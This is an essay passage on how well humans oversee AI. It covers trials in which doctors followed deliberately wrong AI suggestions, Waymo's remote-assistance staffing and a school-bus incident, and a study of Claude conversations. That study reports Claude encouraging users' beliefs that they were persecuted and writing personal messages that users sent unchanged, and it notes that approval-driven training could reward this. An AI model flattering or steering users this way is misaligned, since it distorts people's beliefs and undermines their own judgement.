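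Experience only partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use, so these radiologists met far more errors than they would at work. Rarer errors might be even harder to catch, because doctors would have more reason to trust the AI.

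People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI to diagnose written cases with the help of a chatbot's answers. Doctors who saw answers with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw only correct answers. The trial was small and its patients were fictional, but it used the kind of general-purpose chatbot that doctors now use.

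These experiments measure how people perform when a machine is wrong, so they don't show that people do worse overall. A doctor who follows an excellent system may help more patients than one who works alone. The danger is that the people who are supposed to catch the machine's errors become worse at catching them as the machine improves.

### How much attention remote staff can give

A robotaxi company's staffing limits how much human judgement its cars can get. According to figures Waymo published in February 2026, it has 70 agents on duty around the clock and provides 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 hours of agent time a week, or less than two minutes per ride, even if the agents are never idle.

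Even so, if each request took 30 seconds, the agents could answer about one for every three miles driven. The actual rate of requests is probably much lower, since agents need spare time for busy periods. The staffing figures alone therefore can't settle the disagreement over how independently the cars drive.

The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's remote assistance agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, half the agents are overseas, and signals take 250 milliseconds to reach them, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres in the extra tenth of a second. This delay matters less when agents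 answer questions than it would if they steered the cars.

A remote agent's judgement can matter more than the delay. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software then sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

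The car was standing still and the agent was in the United States, so neither a slow connection nor distance probably explains the agent's wrong answer. Human drivers in five other vehicles also wrongly passed the bus. Nobody was hurt. The software had stopped correctly, and the person assigned to help it introduced the error. Adding a human to an automated system makes it safer only if that person has the time, information and attention to judge better than the machine.

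### Measuring lost influence

Researchers have begun to look for signs that ordinary use of AI weakens people's control over their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that might distort what people believe or value, or lead them to act against their own judgement. In some, Claude encouraged users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent unchanged.

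Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential for such harm, though the rate was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A low rate can still affect many people. If 800 million people each had one chatbot conversation a week, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 800,000 such conversations a week.

The rate also rose over time, which might mean that Claude's behaviour had changed or that people had started to discuss more personal matters with it. The researchers measured only potential harm, because they could see what a user typed but usually not what the user did next.

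Anthropic's Economic Index reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which users delegated a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. A later edition found that some of this increase had reversed. Someone who delegates a task today may do it themselves tomorrow, so more delegation doesn't by itself show that people are losing control. To detect a loss of control, researchers would have to find out whether people could still take the work back.

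These figures don't measure whether companies and governments still need people, which is what matters for gradual disempowerment. A worker could have only helpful conversations with Claude and still lose their job and bargaining power to AI. A chatbot could also give millions of people bad personal advice without making employers and governments any less dependent on them.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, found one possible link between personal use and the wider theory. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. A company that trained its models to win approval could make the problem worse without intending to, and a company that trained them to avoid this might lose customers to a competitor. If so, user satisfaction and competition would not correct the problem, and someone would have to measure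 it separately.
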